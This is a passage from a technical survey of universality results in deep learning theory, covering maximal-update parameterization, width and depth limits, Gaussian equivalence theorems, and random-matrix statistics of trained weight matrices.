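| muP | 1, 1/√n, 1/n | n, 1, 1/n | 1 |

The last column follows from a calculation for the hidden layers. A gradient step changes a neuron's input by the product of the layer's learning rate, the gradient that reaches the neuron, and a sum over the n neurons below. The gradient is of the same order as the output weights. The product is therefore (1/n)(1/√n)(n) = 1/√n for the NTK parameterization and (1)(1/n)(n) = 1 for the maximal update parameterization (muP). Small output weights weaken the gradient, but they let the hidden layers take steps n times larger without making the output diverge. Yang and Hu prove that muP is the only stable parameterization, up to rewritings that leave training unchanged, in which every layer moves as much as it can and the initial output weights also contribute to learning at order 1.

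Putting 1/n in front of every layer does not work in a deeper network. The signal averages away as it passes through the layers, and training starts at a point where the gradient vanishes. *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (2021) shows that a network with one variant of this scaling escapes that point after the first gradient step and then learns features in all layers.

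Standard parameterization, the default in common software, falls in the kernel regime in the infinite-width limit. Finite networks that use it do learn features, but they learn them less as width grows if the learning rate is set to keep training stable. Yang and Hu computed the feature-learning limit exactly for two tasks that depend on learned features, word embedding and image classification from a handful of examples. On both tasks, this limit outperformed the kernel limit and finite networks, and the finite networks approached it as they grew wider. The embeddings of American cities and states were essentially random in the kernel limit, whereas the feature-learning limit separated the cities from the states.

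### Equations for deep networks

For deep networks, a distribution over single neurons is not enough, because random matrices connect the hidden layers. Bordelon and Pehlevan's 2022 theory instead tracks two kernels for each layer. Let hᵢ(x, t) be the input to neuron i for example x at training time t. The feature kernel is

Φ(x, t; x′, s) = (1/n) Σᵢ φ(hᵢ(x, t)) φ(hᵢ(x′, s)),

and the gradient kernel is the same kind of average for the gradients of the output with respect to hᵢ. At infinite width both kernels stop being random. Each neuron's input is then the sum of a Gaussian part, which comes from the initial weights and has the feature kernel of the layer below as its covariance, and a learned part, which depends on the kernels and on the network's past errors. Averaging over this random process gives the kernels back. The equations are self-consistent in that the kernels that go in must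 equal the kernels that come out, and a solver can start from a guess and repeat the calculation until they agree.

The equations no longer involve the width, but they still depend on the data and the training time. With 100 examples and 100 time steps, each kernel is a table of 100 million numbers. The kernels average over neurons, so they show which inputs a layer treats as similar but not what any particular neuron responds to. The random process for a single neuron gives the distribution of neurons' responses. Bordelon and Pehlevan derive the equations at a physicist's level of rigor, and a later section covers the proofs.

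### Transferring learning rates between widths

If muP networks of different widths train alike, a learning rate tuned on a small network should also suit a large one. Yang and Hu tested part of this by training ReLU networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images. The largest usable learning rate fell like 1/width under standard parameterization and stayed constant under muP.

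*Tensor Programs V* (2022) turned the idea into a tuning method. In one experiment, which Simon and colleagues reproduce, transformers of several widths train on the text dataset WikiText-2 over a range of learning rates. Under standard parameterization the best learning rate falls as width grows, while under muP it stays nearly constant. An engineer can therefore tune narrow models, which take less compute to train, and use the same settings for a wide one.

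This is a universality claim about an unusual observable, the learning rate that gives the lowest loss. Networks of two different widths can have the same best learning rate and still reach different losses, so successful transfer is weaker evidence for the limit than matching losses would be. The theorem also doesn't explain why transfer works so well in practice. It holds the data and the number of steps fixed while the width goes to infinity, whereas real models have widths far smaller than the number of training examples. Simon and colleagues point to work by Noci and colleagues (2024), Ghosh and colleagues (2025) and Hayou (2025), which gives evidence that, under muP, a few statistics of the networks' spectra stabilize at modest widths and approximately determine the best hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that training does not adjust).

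### Do networks of different widths agree?

A more direct test is to train the same architecture at many widths and compare the resulting networks. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues, 2023) did this under muP for ResNets (convolutional image classifiers) and transformers. It compared their losses, outputs on individual test points, hidden representations and attention patterns, using the widest network as a stand-in for the infinite one. In the main experiments, the networks rarely or never saw an example twice.

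The width needed for agreement depended on the task. On CIFAR-5m, a set of 5 million small images, networks of width 128 matched wider ones throughout one pass through the data. On ImageNet, a harder image set, networks of width 512 came close to matching wider ones over four passes with heavily altered copies of the images. Transformers needed a width of about 4,000 for one pass through the text collection Wikitext-103. These widths are all realistic, since GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has widths up to 12,288.

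On all three datasets, the outputs on individual held-out examples also moved steadily closer to those of the widest network as width grew. Inside the ResNets, the distribution of neuron inputs started out Gaussian and became clearly non-Gaussian during training, with nearly the same final shape at different widths. The similarity between hidden kernels, and between the transformers' attention matrices, also increased with width. Mean-field theory predicts all this, and the NTK parameterization did not show the same consistency. But the representation measures are averages over neurons, and in some plots also over several random initializations, so they do not establish that networks of different widths contain the same circuits.

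On the harder tasks, the narrow networks matched the infinite-width limit early in training and then fell behind, so the width needed to match it increased with training time. Part of the gap comes from random variation in the starting weights, and averaging the outputs of several networks removes that part. The rest is systematic, since an average over many narrow networks still did worse than a single wide one.

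Vyas and colleagues fitted the loss late in training as C·N^(−β) + D, where N is the width, with R² above 0.99. The close fit supports the existence of a limit, which shrinking differences between successive widths would not establish on their own. But the exponent β differed between tasks and was far from 1, the value that the standard expansion around the mean-field limit predicts for every task. Halving the gap to the limit takes a network twice as wide if β is 1, but four times as wide if β is 0.5.

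Training on repeated data weakened the agreement. On a 200,000-image subset of CIFAR-5m, training losses did not converge at any width tested, although test performance did. When half the labels in a 50,000-image subset were wrong, some averages of narrow networks beat averages of wider ones.

Vyas and colleagues claim consistency only for a fixed training time. Developers of large language models usually increase the training data along with the model's size, so a larger model may end training no closer to its limit than a smaller one. According to Simon and colleagues, a theory of this case probably needs a joint limit, in which data and model size grow together.

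### Depth limits

Depth raises the same questions as width. Most modern networks are residual, meaning each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers instead of replacing the list. With L layers, these additions must be multiplied by a factor that shrinks with L to keep the total finite. If the factor is 1/√L, the layers' random initial contributions add up to order 1, and the list changes randomly from layer to layer, like the position of a diffusing particle. If it is 1/L, the random parts cancel and the list changes smoothly with depth. Simon and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Dey and colleagues as evidence that transformers reach qualitatively different solutions in the two limits, and they consider it unclear which limit matters more.

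Width and depth limits commute if the result does not depend on which grows first, or on their ratio. They do not commute for the non-residual linear networks of the previous section, where the logarithm of the kernel value has variance 2L/n. This variance is zero if the width n goes to infinity first, and 2 if n and the depth L grow together at equal size. In a linear residual network with multiplier 1/√L, each layer adds a variance of about 4/(nL), so L layers add about 4/n, which goes to zero as the width grows, whatever the depth.

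That argument relies on the weights being independent, and training makes them dependent. *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (Zhang and Hayou, 2026) extends the result to any fixed number of gradient steps. After one step on an example with label y, the output of a typical network approaches ηyqe, where η is the learning rate, q is the average squared entry of the input and e ≈ 2.718. But at any fixed width, the mean square of the output over random initializations goes to infinity as depth grows, because rare initializations produce enormous updates.

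Gradient clipping, a standard technique that caps the size of each update, removes the problem. With clipping, Zhang and Hayou bound the root-mean-square error by a constant times (1/√n + 1/√L). The theorem covers only networks without activation functions.

### What the limit leaves free

Given an architecture, a sequence of training data and a distribution of initial weights, the feature-learning limit determines the trained network's output on every input, its hidden kernels and its distribution over neurons. Changing the architecture, the data or the initial distribution changes the limit, so feature learning loses some universality. A kernel that evolves during training also depends on the labels, unlike the NTK.

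The initialization scale matters as much as the width scaling. Suppose the initial weights in the solvable network above, with multiplier 1/n, have standard deviation s instead of 1. At s = 10, the growth factor m is 1.005, as in the 1/√n network with 10,000 neurons, and u and v have a correlation of 0.01 after training. The correlation is 0.71 at s = 1 and above 0.999 at s = 0.1, where m ≈ 14. All three infinitely wide networks compute exactly the same function, f(x) = x, but at s = 10 the neurons remain almost as random as they started, while at s = 0.1 every neuron has nearly equal incoming and outgoing weights.

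Nonlinear networks of ordinary size show the same effect. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Chizat and colleagues in which a network with 200 ReLU neurons learns to imitate one with three. With a small output multiplier, the weights grew and clustered around the three directions used by the smaller network. With a multiplier 300 times larger, the loss still fell but the weights barely moved, so a researcher looking for the three features would not find them.

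### The Discretization Hypothesis

Many theorists go further and treat real networks in general as approximations to infinite ones. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis. They compare a practical network to a numerical solution of a differential equation on a grid, where width and depth set how fine the grid is, and suggest that the learning rate, batch size and dataset size may play similar roles. They hold that finite size typically worsens performance but saves data, time, memory and computation. Showing that finite size has a general benefit that nothing else can provide would falsify the hypothesis. They add that nobody has yet made it precise or proved it.

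Narrow networks did systematically worse in the width experiments, which supports the hypothesis. The runs with wrong labels look like evidence against it, but they do not meet the stated standard. The benefit to narrow networks appeared in one artificial setting, and less training or some other protection against overfitting might achieve the same.

In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), Roberts, Yaida and Hanin call the strict infinite-width limit of the kernel regime a poor model of deep networks because it lacks representation learning. They restore that ability with finite-width corrections, so finite width is a benefit in that parameterization. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because networks parameterized with muP learn features even at infinite width.

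The hypothesis is hard to refute in its present form, because anyone who claims a benefit of finite size has to rule out every other way of getting it, including parameterizations that nobody has tried. A sharper version would specify the limit. The multipliers 1/L and 1/√L define two different infinitely deep networks, and a given transformer may approximate one well and the other poorly.

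## When data and random features can be replaced by Gaussian ones

The limits in the last two sections hold the data fixed while the network grows. Another family of results lets the number of training examples grow too, and replaces a complicated random vector, such as a hidden layer's outputs, with a Gaussian vector that has the same mean and covariance. This is called Gaussian equivalence.

### The model and the claim

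The theorem of Hu and Lu, which served as the first example of a universality claim, concerns a network with one hidden layer of n units, f(x) = (1/√n) Σᵢ vᵢ φ(uᵢ·x). The uᵢ are random vectors of length about 1 that stay fixed during training. The input x has d independent standard normal entries, and the label y depends on x only through w·x, where w is an unknown vector of length 1. Training chooses the output weights vᵢ, called the readout, to minimize the loss over N examples plus a penalty on large weights. In the proportional limit, N/d and n/d stay fixed as d grows.

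The Gaussian model keeps everything except the neurons' outputs. In place of φ(uᵢ·x) it uses

μ₀ + μ₁ uᵢ·x + μ₂ zᵢ,

where zᵢ is a new standard normal draw for every neuron and every example. With h a standard normal variable, the constants are μ₀ = E[φ(h)], μ₁ = E[hφ(h)] and μ₂² = E[φ(h)²] − μ₀² − μ₁².

The theorem shows that the two models have the same training and test errors in the limit, and that the gap in training error shrinks like 1/√n up to logarithmic factors. It does not show that their individual readout weights agree, or that they give the same output on a particular input.

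### Splitting an activation function

ReLU shows what the replacement discards. Since ReLU(h) = h/2 + |h|/2, it splits into a constant, a linear part and a residual:

ReLU(h) = 0.399 + 0.5h + 0.5(|h| − 0.798).

The residual has mean 0, and it is uncorrelated with h because |h| is the same for h and −h. Its standard deviation is μ₂ = 0.301. The linear part accounts for about 73 percent of the variance of a neuron's output, and the residual for the other 27 percent. The Gaussian model replaces the residual with noise, even though the residual in the real network is an exact function of the input.

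The swap works because the residuals of different neurons are nearly uncorrelated. Two random vectors uᵢ and uⱼ have an overlap r = uᵢ·uⱼ of about 1/√d, or 0.07 when d = 200. The linear parts of the two outputs have covariance r/4, about 0.018, while the residuals have covariance of about r²/(4π), or 0.0004. Part of the residual covariance comes from a shift common to all neurons, which depends on the length of the input. The rest varies in sign from pair to pair, and its combined effect on any readout is at most of order √n/d, which vanishes if n grows in proportion to d.

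The readout therefore receives a noisy linear function of the input. If the label is (w·x)² − 1, which has no linear part, a readout trained with squared loss does no better than predicting a constant in this limit. Counting coefficients leads to the same conclusion, since with d = 200 there are 20,100 squares and products of input entries, and 600 examples cannot determine a coefficient for each.

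### Where only two moments survive

Hu and Lu swap the training examples one at a time, as in Lindeberg's argument. Take one example and let v be the readout that training would choose without it. Call s = (1/√n) Σᵢ vᵢφ(uᵢ·x) the score of that example. Adding the example back raises the minimum loss by approximately

min over z of [ℓ(z, y) + (s − z)²/(2γ)],

where ℓ is the loss, z is the score after retraining, and γ measures how easily the readout can adjust. In the limit, γ is the same constant for both models, so the example matters only through its score and its label.

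The readout v does not depend on the example, so s is a sum of n weakly dependent terms with fixed coefficients. By a central limit theorem, s and w·x are then jointly normal. Their joint distribution is determined by their means and covariances, which the two models share, so no other detail of φ matters. The theorem requires that no single readout weight dominate the sum, and Hu and Lu prove that the weights stay small enough.

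For squared loss, ℓ = (y − z)²/2, the minimum above equals (y − s)²/(2(1 + γ)). Its average depends only on second moments, whether or not the score is normal, which is why the equivalence often holds for squared loss when it fails for other losses.

### Extension to trained neurons

Hu and Lu's proof requires a convex loss and a strongly convex penalty, which guarantee that replacing one example with its Gaussian version barely changes the best readout. Montanari and Saeed (2022), in *Universality of Empirical Risk Minimization*, remove this restriction. They rotate all the data gradually from the original to the Gaussian version and bound the change in the minimum loss, without tracking where the minimum lies. Under mild conditions on the loss, their theorem covers any model whose output depends on the data through a fixed number k of linear projections, including a network with k hidden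 neurons whose incoming weights are all trained.

A domain of Gaussianity is a set of weight vectors θ for which θ·x is approximately normal, uniformly over the set. If the weights are restricted to such a set during training, the minimum training error has the same limit for the original and the Gaussian data. For inputs with independent entries, it is enough that no entry of θ is large, so that every neuron spreads its weight over many inputs.

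The condition applies to fresh data. On the training examples, the fitted model's scores generally do not become normally distributed, even when the data are Gaussian, because the weights have adapted to those examples.

Saeed and Montanari tested a non-convex case with a tanh output and 200 examples, using either random features or the gradient features of the kernel regime. Training and test errors closely matched those of the Gaussian model, and the fitted weights lay in the domain of Gaussianity without being constrained to it.

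Proving that test error is universal requires additional assumptions, because two solutions with the same training error can make different predictions. When a model has enough parameters to fit its training data perfectly, Saeed and Montanari show under regularity conditions that the lowest and highest test errors among the near-perfect fits are universal. Their theorem does not determine which of these fits gradient descent finds.

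So Gaussian equivalence can hold even when a network learns some features. The k neurons may move far from their starting weights and settle on useful directions, as long as the data look Gaussian along those directions. The result covers only fixed k and the global minimum, so it is far from a theory of ordinary training, but it is a counterexample to the rule that equivalence implies no learned features.

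### Directions that are not Gaussian

Saeed and Montanari give an example in which the best weights lie outside the domain. Each input has d independent entries, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the weight vector θ has length 1. The loss is |1 − |t|| if the score t = θ·x lies between −2 and 2, and 1 otherwise. If θ puts all its weight on one input entry, the score is always 1 or −1 and the loss is exactly 0. For Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance, every fixed θ has an expected loss of about 0.52, and with enough examples per dimension the minimum training loss stays above a positive constant. The equivalence fails because the best θ for the original inputs uses only one entry.

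The first two moments cannot reveal this detector. For coin flips, θ·x has mean 0 and variance 1 whatever the direction of θ. Its average fourth power is

3 − 2 Σⱼ θⱼ⁴,

which is 1 for a single entry and 2.98 for weights spread equally over 100 entries. For Gaussian inputs it is 3 in every direction. A standard normal vector looks the same from all directions, so training on it has no reason to prefer individual entries, unless the labels or the starting weights single them out. Localized filters, such as neurons that respond to one small region of an input, must in this setting come from higher moments.

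Dependence between entries can also break the equivalence. In another of Saeed and Montanari's examples, each input has one nonzero entry, equal to √d or −√d, in a random position. Every weight vector with entries ±1/√d then gives a score of 1 or −1. If the loss is the absolute value of the score, its minimum over these vectors is 1, while for matching Gaussian inputs it is at most about 0.80.

### Classes with non-Gaussian signals

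Classification data usually come in clusters, which a single Gaussian describes badly. The natural fix is to model each class with its own Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance. Dandi and colleagues proved that this works if the classifier's scores are approximately normal within each class. Mai and Liao (2024), in *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures*, object that nobody can check this condition from the data distribution alone, and solve a model in which it can fail.

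In Mai and Liao's model, an input is a sum of p fixed vectors, each multiplied by an independent random factor. A few informative factors have the form ys + e, where y is the class (1 or −1), s is the strength of the signal and e is noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The other factors are pure noise. They prove that, as p and the number of examples grow in proportion, the training and test errors match those of the Gaussian mixture if and only if the noise e in every informative factor is Gaussian. The distribution of the uninformative factors does not matter.

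Suppose there is one informative factor with s = √2, the value in several of their simulations. The ideal linear classifier checks the sign of that factor. It errs on 7.9 percent of inputs if e is Gaussian and on 9.2 percent if e is uniform over an interval. If e is a coin flip, the factor is 0.41 or 2.41 for one class and −0.41 or −2.41 for the other, so the classifier makes no errors. The class means and covariances are the same in all three cases.

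Whether training can exploit the difference between the original data and the matching Gaussian mixture depends on the loss. Under squared loss, the classifiers trained on each behave alike in the limit, although the error on the original data still differs from the Gaussian prediction. Under other losses, the two classifiers differ. With 800 examples, 200 dimensions and one of two informative factors driven by coin flips, logistic loss beat squared loss even after the penalty was tuned. It did not on the matching Gaussian mixture, in line with earlier proofs that squared loss is optimal there. Choosing the loss based on the Gaussian model would therefore have produced a worse classifier for the original data.

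### Quadratically many examples

The equivalence can fail even when the inputs are Gaussian. Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, study the random-feature network when N and n both grow like d². In this regime √n/d, which bounded the effect of the residuals above, no longer vanishes. The second-order part of each neuron's output becomes a usable signal, and there are enough examples to learn from it.

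Suppose the label depends on t = w·x and the readout learns its second-order part. The score then contains a multiple of (t² − 1)/√2, which has mean 0 and variance 1, like a standard normal, but is positive only 32 percent of the time instead of 50 percent. If the label is instead built from a random quadratic polynomial, it adds small contributions from many directions, and a central limit theorem makes the sum Gaussian.

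In one simulation, Wen and colleagues used ReLU features, d = 50 and 1,250 examples, and compared a random polynomial label with a label that depends on one direction. The Gaussian model makes the same prediction for both labels. That prediction was correct for the random polynomial under every loss they tried, but for the other label it was correct only when both the training loss and the test loss were squared.

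Their correction, the conditional Gaussian equivalent, keeps t and the parts of the features that depend on t and t², and replaces everything else with Gaussian variables. If the label depends on s directions, the model contains s(s + 1)/2 non-Gaussian features. Wen and colleagues prove that the corrected model gives the right limits for training and test error. The proof assumes a polynomial activation function whose linear coefficient shrinks slowly as d grows, and the test-error result also requires a loss with more curvature. Simulations with ReLU suggest that the result holds more broadly.

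The corrected model also predicts how many neurons the network needs to classify every training example correctly. Simulations with d = 50 and 1,125 examples matched its predictions, while the ordinary Gaussian model predicted the wrong threshold.

The correction narrows the universality class. Constructing the ordinary Gaussian features requires only μ₀, μ₁, μ₂ and the random vectors uᵢ, not the label. The corrected features also depend on which directions the label depends on, so two tasks on the same inputs can need different replacements.

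### One gradient step on the first layer

Wen and colleagues keep the first layer random. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (2022) studies how one gradient step on that layer improves the representation. A rough calculation, not a theorem, shows why a large step could break the Gaussian equivalence.

Take ReLU neurons, squared loss, the label y = w·x and an initial output near zero. The step moves uᵢ in proportion to vᵢ times the average of yx over the examples that activate neuron i. With many examples per dimension, this average is close to w/2, so every neuron moves along the same direction:

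uᵢ → uᵢ + sᵢw,

where sᵢ is proportional to vᵢ and to the learning rate. Suppose half the neurons have sᵢ = 1 and the other half sᵢ = −1. Before the step, the average output of all the neurons is about 0.40 whatever the value of t = w·x. Afterwards it is 0.40 at t = 0 and 1.01 at t = 2 or −2. The hidden layer now contains a curved function of t that a readout can use by giving all neurons equal weight, whereas the linear Gaussian model would treat this curvature as noise.

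This result depends on the size of the step and on the label. If sᵢ is only ±0.07, about the size of the random overlap between uᵢ and w at d = 200, the same average rises by 0.004 between t = 0 and t = 2. For y = (w·x)² − 1, the typical movement along w is about a ninth as large at the same learning rate, because this label lacks the linear part that provides most of the signal in the first step.

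Once t is fixed, the rest of each neuron's input is still random, so a conditional replacement like that of Wen and colleagues is a natural one to try. Their theorem does not cover this case, because it requires the weights to be independent of the data.

A simpler way to combine a trained first layer with the ordinary equivalence is to train the readout on examples that the first layer has never seen. The features are then again a fixed function of fresh inputs. Saeed and Montanari's theorem places conditions on the distribution of the features, not on how they arose, so it can apply if the scores are close to normal. Wen and colleagues cite numerical studies in which Gaussian models accurately predicted errors for features from trained networks and for real data. In such cases the covariance of the features already contains what the first layer learned, and a researcher has to measure it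 in the trained network. The Gaussian model then predicts how well a readout will perform on those features, but not which features another network would learn.

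## Random-matrix laws in trained weight matrices

Using Gaussian equivalence to describe a trained layer requires running data through the network to measure the covariance of the layer's features, but the layer's weights can be studied without data. They start out random, and random matrix theory, the branch of probability that deals with large matrices of random entries, precisely predicts their initial statistics. Researchers compare trained matrices with these predictions to see what training has changed.

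Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions that it maps to perpendicular output directions, stretching or shrinking each by some factor. The factors are its singular values, and the directions are its singular vectors. A layer responds most strongly to inputs along the directions with the largest singular values.

### The Marchenko-Pastur law

Let W have n rows and m columns, with m no larger than n, and independent entries with mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance matrix X = WᵀW/n contains the average products of pairs of columns, and its eigenvalues are the squared singular values of W divided by n. As n and m grow at a fixed ratio q = m/n, the eigenvalues fill the interval from λ₋ = (1 − √q)² to λ₊ = (1 + √q)² with density

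ρ(λ) = √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πqλ).

This is the Marchenko-Pastur law. For a 1000 by 500 matrix, √q is 0.707, so the eigenvalues lie between about 0.086 and 2.91. If the columns were exactly uncorrelated, every eigenvalue would be 1. The spread comes from chance correlations of about 0.03 between the two columns in each of the 124,750 pairs.

The law has been proved for any entry distribution with finite variance, including coin flips. But the density depends on the type of matrix. A symmetric matrix with independent entries has a semicircular eigenvalue density, and correlations between entries produce many other shapes.

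### Spacings and edges

Statistics of neighbouring eigenvalues are much more universal. Rescale the eigenvalues so that the average gap between neighbours is 1 everywhere. For a wide range of real symmetric random matrices, including covariance matrices, the gaps s then closely follow the Wigner surmise,

P(s) = (πs/2) exp(−πs²/4).

The factor s in the Wigner surmise means eigenvalues repel each other. A 2 by 2 symmetric matrix with diagonal entries a and c and off-diagonal entry b has a gap of √((a − c)² + 4b²), which is zero only if a = c and b = 0. Under the surmise, about 0.8 percent of gaps are below a tenth of the average, compared with 9.5 percent for independently placed eigenvalues. Repulsion also makes the spectrum rigid. In a stretch that contains 100 eigenvalues on average, the variance of the count is about 1.4 for a large random matrix and 100 for independent eigenvalues.

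The largest eigenvalue follows its own universal law, the Tracy-Widom distribution, if very large entries are rare enough. For the 1000 by 500 matrix, the largest eigenvalue averages about 2.88, with a standard deviation of about 0.03.

### When a signal leaves the bulk

Suppose training adds a single pattern to the random matrix W, giving W + θ√n·uvᵀ, where u and v are unit vectors and θ measures the pattern's strength. The added term maps inputs along v to outputs along u. The first gradient step in the previous section, which moved every neuron along w, adds a matrix of this kind.

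In the limit, the pattern produces an eigenvalue above the bulk only if θ exceeds q^(1/4). The outlier then lies at

(1 + θ²)(q + θ²)/θ².

For q = 0.5 the threshold is 0.841, so there is no outlier at θ = 0.8. At θ = 1 the outlier lies at 3.0, just above the edge, and the cosine between its singular vector and v is only 0.58. At θ = 2 the outlier lies at 5.6 and the cosine is 0.93.

### Measurements on trained networks

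*Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (Thamm, Staats and Rosenow, 2022) studied small networks trained on CIFAR-10 and the larger image classifiers AlexNet and VGG. In a fully connected network with hidden layers of 512 neurons, most singular values of the second hidden layer's matrix still followed a Marchenko-Pastur shape after training, although the fit needed an extra free parameter. A few larger singular values had appeared above that distribution.

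A standard test of fit did not reject the Wigner surmise for the gaps at the 5 percent level in any layer tested, although some layers had only a few hundred gaps, too few to detect small deviations. The counts in longer stretches also varied as little as predicted. In most networks, only the singular vectors with the largest singular values had entries that clearly departed from the normal distribution expected of random vectors.

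Thamm and colleagues then varied a multiplier on the network's output to move it between the kernel and feature-learning regimes. Test accuracy was 50.4 percent for the network closest to the kernel regime, 55.2 percent for an intermediate one, and 52.7 percent for the one with the strongest feature learning. The gaps between singular values followed the Wigner surmise in all three networks, so the regimes could not be told apart by these gaps. They differed in the density of singular values, since feature learning produced more large singular values and the kernel regime left the spectrum almost unchanged.

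Baskerville, Granziol and Keating (2021), in *Appearance of random matrix theory in deep learning*, found the same gap statistics in the Hessians (matrices of second derivatives of the loss) of small networks, after discarding eigenvalues that were numerically zero. The overall eigenvalue densities did not resemble those of standard random matrices. The gap statistics did not discernibly differ between trained and untrained networks.

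### Removing singular values

Setting some singular values to zero and measuring the loss in accuracy tests whether the network relies on them. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2022), in *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices*, removed singular values in order, starting with the smallest. In one layer of a small convolutional network trained on correct labels, they could remove about 90 percent of the values before training accuracy fell sharply. When the labels were random and the network had to memorize them, they could remove only about 30 percent. In AlexNet and VGG19, test accuracy also depended only on the largest values.

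Language models gave a different result. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, studied the transformers BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B. In Pythia they removed one tenth of the singular values at a time from all matrices of a given type. Removing the largest tenth hurt text prediction most, but in the two matrices of the feedforward layers, removing the smallest tenth hurt it more than removing a tenth from the middle.

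These small singular values also lay outside the random-matrix law. For a rectangular matrix, the law has a lower edge above zero, so training can push singular values below that edge as well as above the upper one. Singular vectors whose values lay beyond either edge tended to align with the main directions of variation in the layer's inputs, while those in the bulk mostly did not.

Fine-tuning BERT (training it further on a narrower task, in this case answering yes/no questions) made its smallest values important. Removing them before fine-tuning barely changed the final accuracy, but removing them afterwards reduced it sharply. Staats and colleagues suggest that compressing a language model could therefore erase its alignment training, but they did not test this directly.

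Removing singular values shows what a network depends on, which may differ from what a matrix has learned. In another experiment in the same paper, the first two layers of an image classifier stayed frozen at their random initial values while the rest trained, and the network reached 46 percent accuracy. Removing singular values that made up 80 percent of the total in those two layers lowered its accuracy to chance. The same removal lowered a fully trained network's accuracy only from 53.5 to 50 percent. The frozen matrices contained no information about the task, but the later layers had learned to use their random outputs.

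### Heavy-tailed classes

The Marchenko-Pastur law fails when very large entries are common. Suppose the probability that an entry exceeds t in size falls as t^(−μ). One huge entry w produces a singular value close to |w| by itself, so its contribution to the eigenvalues grows as w², and the density of large eigenvalues falls as λ^(−1−μ/2). For independent entries there are three classes:

- If μ is above 4, both the Marchenko-Pastur density and the Tracy-Widom law hold.
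- If μ is between 2 and 4, the density has the same limit, but the largest entries determine the largest eigenvalues.
- If μ is below 2, the variance is infinite and the limiting density itself has a power-law tail.

Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that the weight matrices of nearly every large modern network they examined resemble heavy-tailed random matrices. They described a progression in which a matrix first looks random, then develops outliers, then loses its distinct bulk and becomes heavy-tailed. In a further, extreme phase, only a few large eigenvalues remain. When they reduced the batch size (the number of examples per training step) from 500 to 2, the fully connected layers of a small network moved from the random phase to the heavy-tailed one, and the network's test accuracy rose.

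A weight matrix can have a heavy-tailed spectrum without having heavy-tailed entries. *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) acknowledges that trained weight matrices are strongly correlated, not random. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) suggests that the tails could come from correlations between weights or from heavy-tailed distributions of individual weights. It shows that training noise can produce heavy-tailed weights, but leaves open whether this explains the spectra. The singular vectors could help distinguish the two explanations, because if a few huge weights caused the tail, the corresponding vectors would be concentrated on the neurons those weights connect.

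Thamm and colleagues questioned whether the tails of trained weight spectra are power laws. They tested eight layers from four networks and rejected a power law for six of the layers. For two of those six, a power law with an exponential cutoff fitted significantly better. They regard fitted exponents as a heuristic for comparing spectra. Martin and Mahoney's approach partly allows for such deviations because it fits a power law only over a bounded range of eigenvalues. Such a fit is enough for a descriptive statistic, but assigning a matrix to a universality class requires evidence about the tail itself.

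### Predicting accuracy from weights alone

The main practical claim for the heavy-tailed theory is that it can be used to judge a network without any data. In *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020) fitted an exponent α to the eigenvalue density of each layer and multiplied it by the logarithm of the layer's largest eigenvalue. They averaged the results over layers to get a "weighted alpha", which the theory predicts is lower in better networks. The table shows the share of variation in reported test error (R²) explained by this measure and by a simpler one, the average logarithm of the largest eigenvalue, within four series of image classifiers.

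| Series | Models | Largest eigenvalue only | Weighted alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Weighted alpha fits clearly better in the largest series, but the simpler measure fits better in two of the others. All four measures in the study ranked the five ResNets and the four DenseNets perfectly, so those series provide little evidence for power laws in particular. Models in a series also differ systematically in depth, and if deeper models do better, any quantity that changes steadily with depth will correlate with accuracy.

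The training recipe is another possible confounder. In the batch-size experiment, one setting changed both the spectrum and the accuracy, so the exponent may partly reflect how a network was trained. It could then mislead when another change to the recipe affects accuracy but not the exponent. Martin and colleagues report that the average exponent separates well-trained from poorly trained models better than matrix norms do, and say their analysis does not require knowing the mechanism. This supports using the exponent as a diagnostic but does not explain what causes it.

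*Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) predicted the accuracy of networks in a collection of 120,000 convolutional networks with an R² above 0.98, using simple weight statistics and no power law. Its predictors could also rank networks trained on a dataset the predictors had not seen. But they had to be trained on other networks with known accuracy, whereas weighted alpha can rank models without such examples.

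Measurements of transformers cast doubt on the broadest version of the heavy-tailed theory, Martin and Mahoney's speculation that all large, well-optimized networks would have heavy-tailed weight matrices. In BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B, the matrices that produce the attention layers' output stayed much closer to the Marchenko-Pastur law than the query matrices, which help to compute the attention scores, a difference that a single label for the whole network would miss.

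### Datasets pass the same test

Data matrices also show random-matrix statistics. Levi and Oz (2023), in *The Underlying Scaling Laws and Universal Statistical Structure of Complex Datasets*, computed the covariance between pixels for five image collections, including handwritten digits, small photographs and faces. For each pair of neighbouring gaps between eigenvalues, they divided the smaller gap by the larger. This ratio averages about 0.536 for random matrices and 0.386 for independently placed eigenvalues. The image collections agreed with the random-matrix prediction, and so did Gaussian data with a simple correlation structure.

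Apart from the few largest eigenvalues, the i-th eigenvalue fell roughly as i^(−1−a), where a was positive for the real images but about −1 for uncorrelated noise. Adding noise to a dataset of clothing pictures moved a continuously from about 1/4 to −1. The correlated Gaussian data could reproduce the decay of the real datasets, so Gaussian variables can have a power-law spectrum if they are suitably correlated.

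*The Universal Statistical Structure and Scaling Laws of Chaos and Turbulence* (Levi and Oz, 2023) reports that covariance matrices of simulated turbulence, photographs and pure noise all passed the gap test. This supports using random matrices to model fluctuations in the spectrum of a large dataset, but passing the test doesn't show that two datasets contain similar images, or any images. Single photographs treated as matrices failed the test, so averaging over many samples had removed a visible difference.

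### Learned structure inside the bulk

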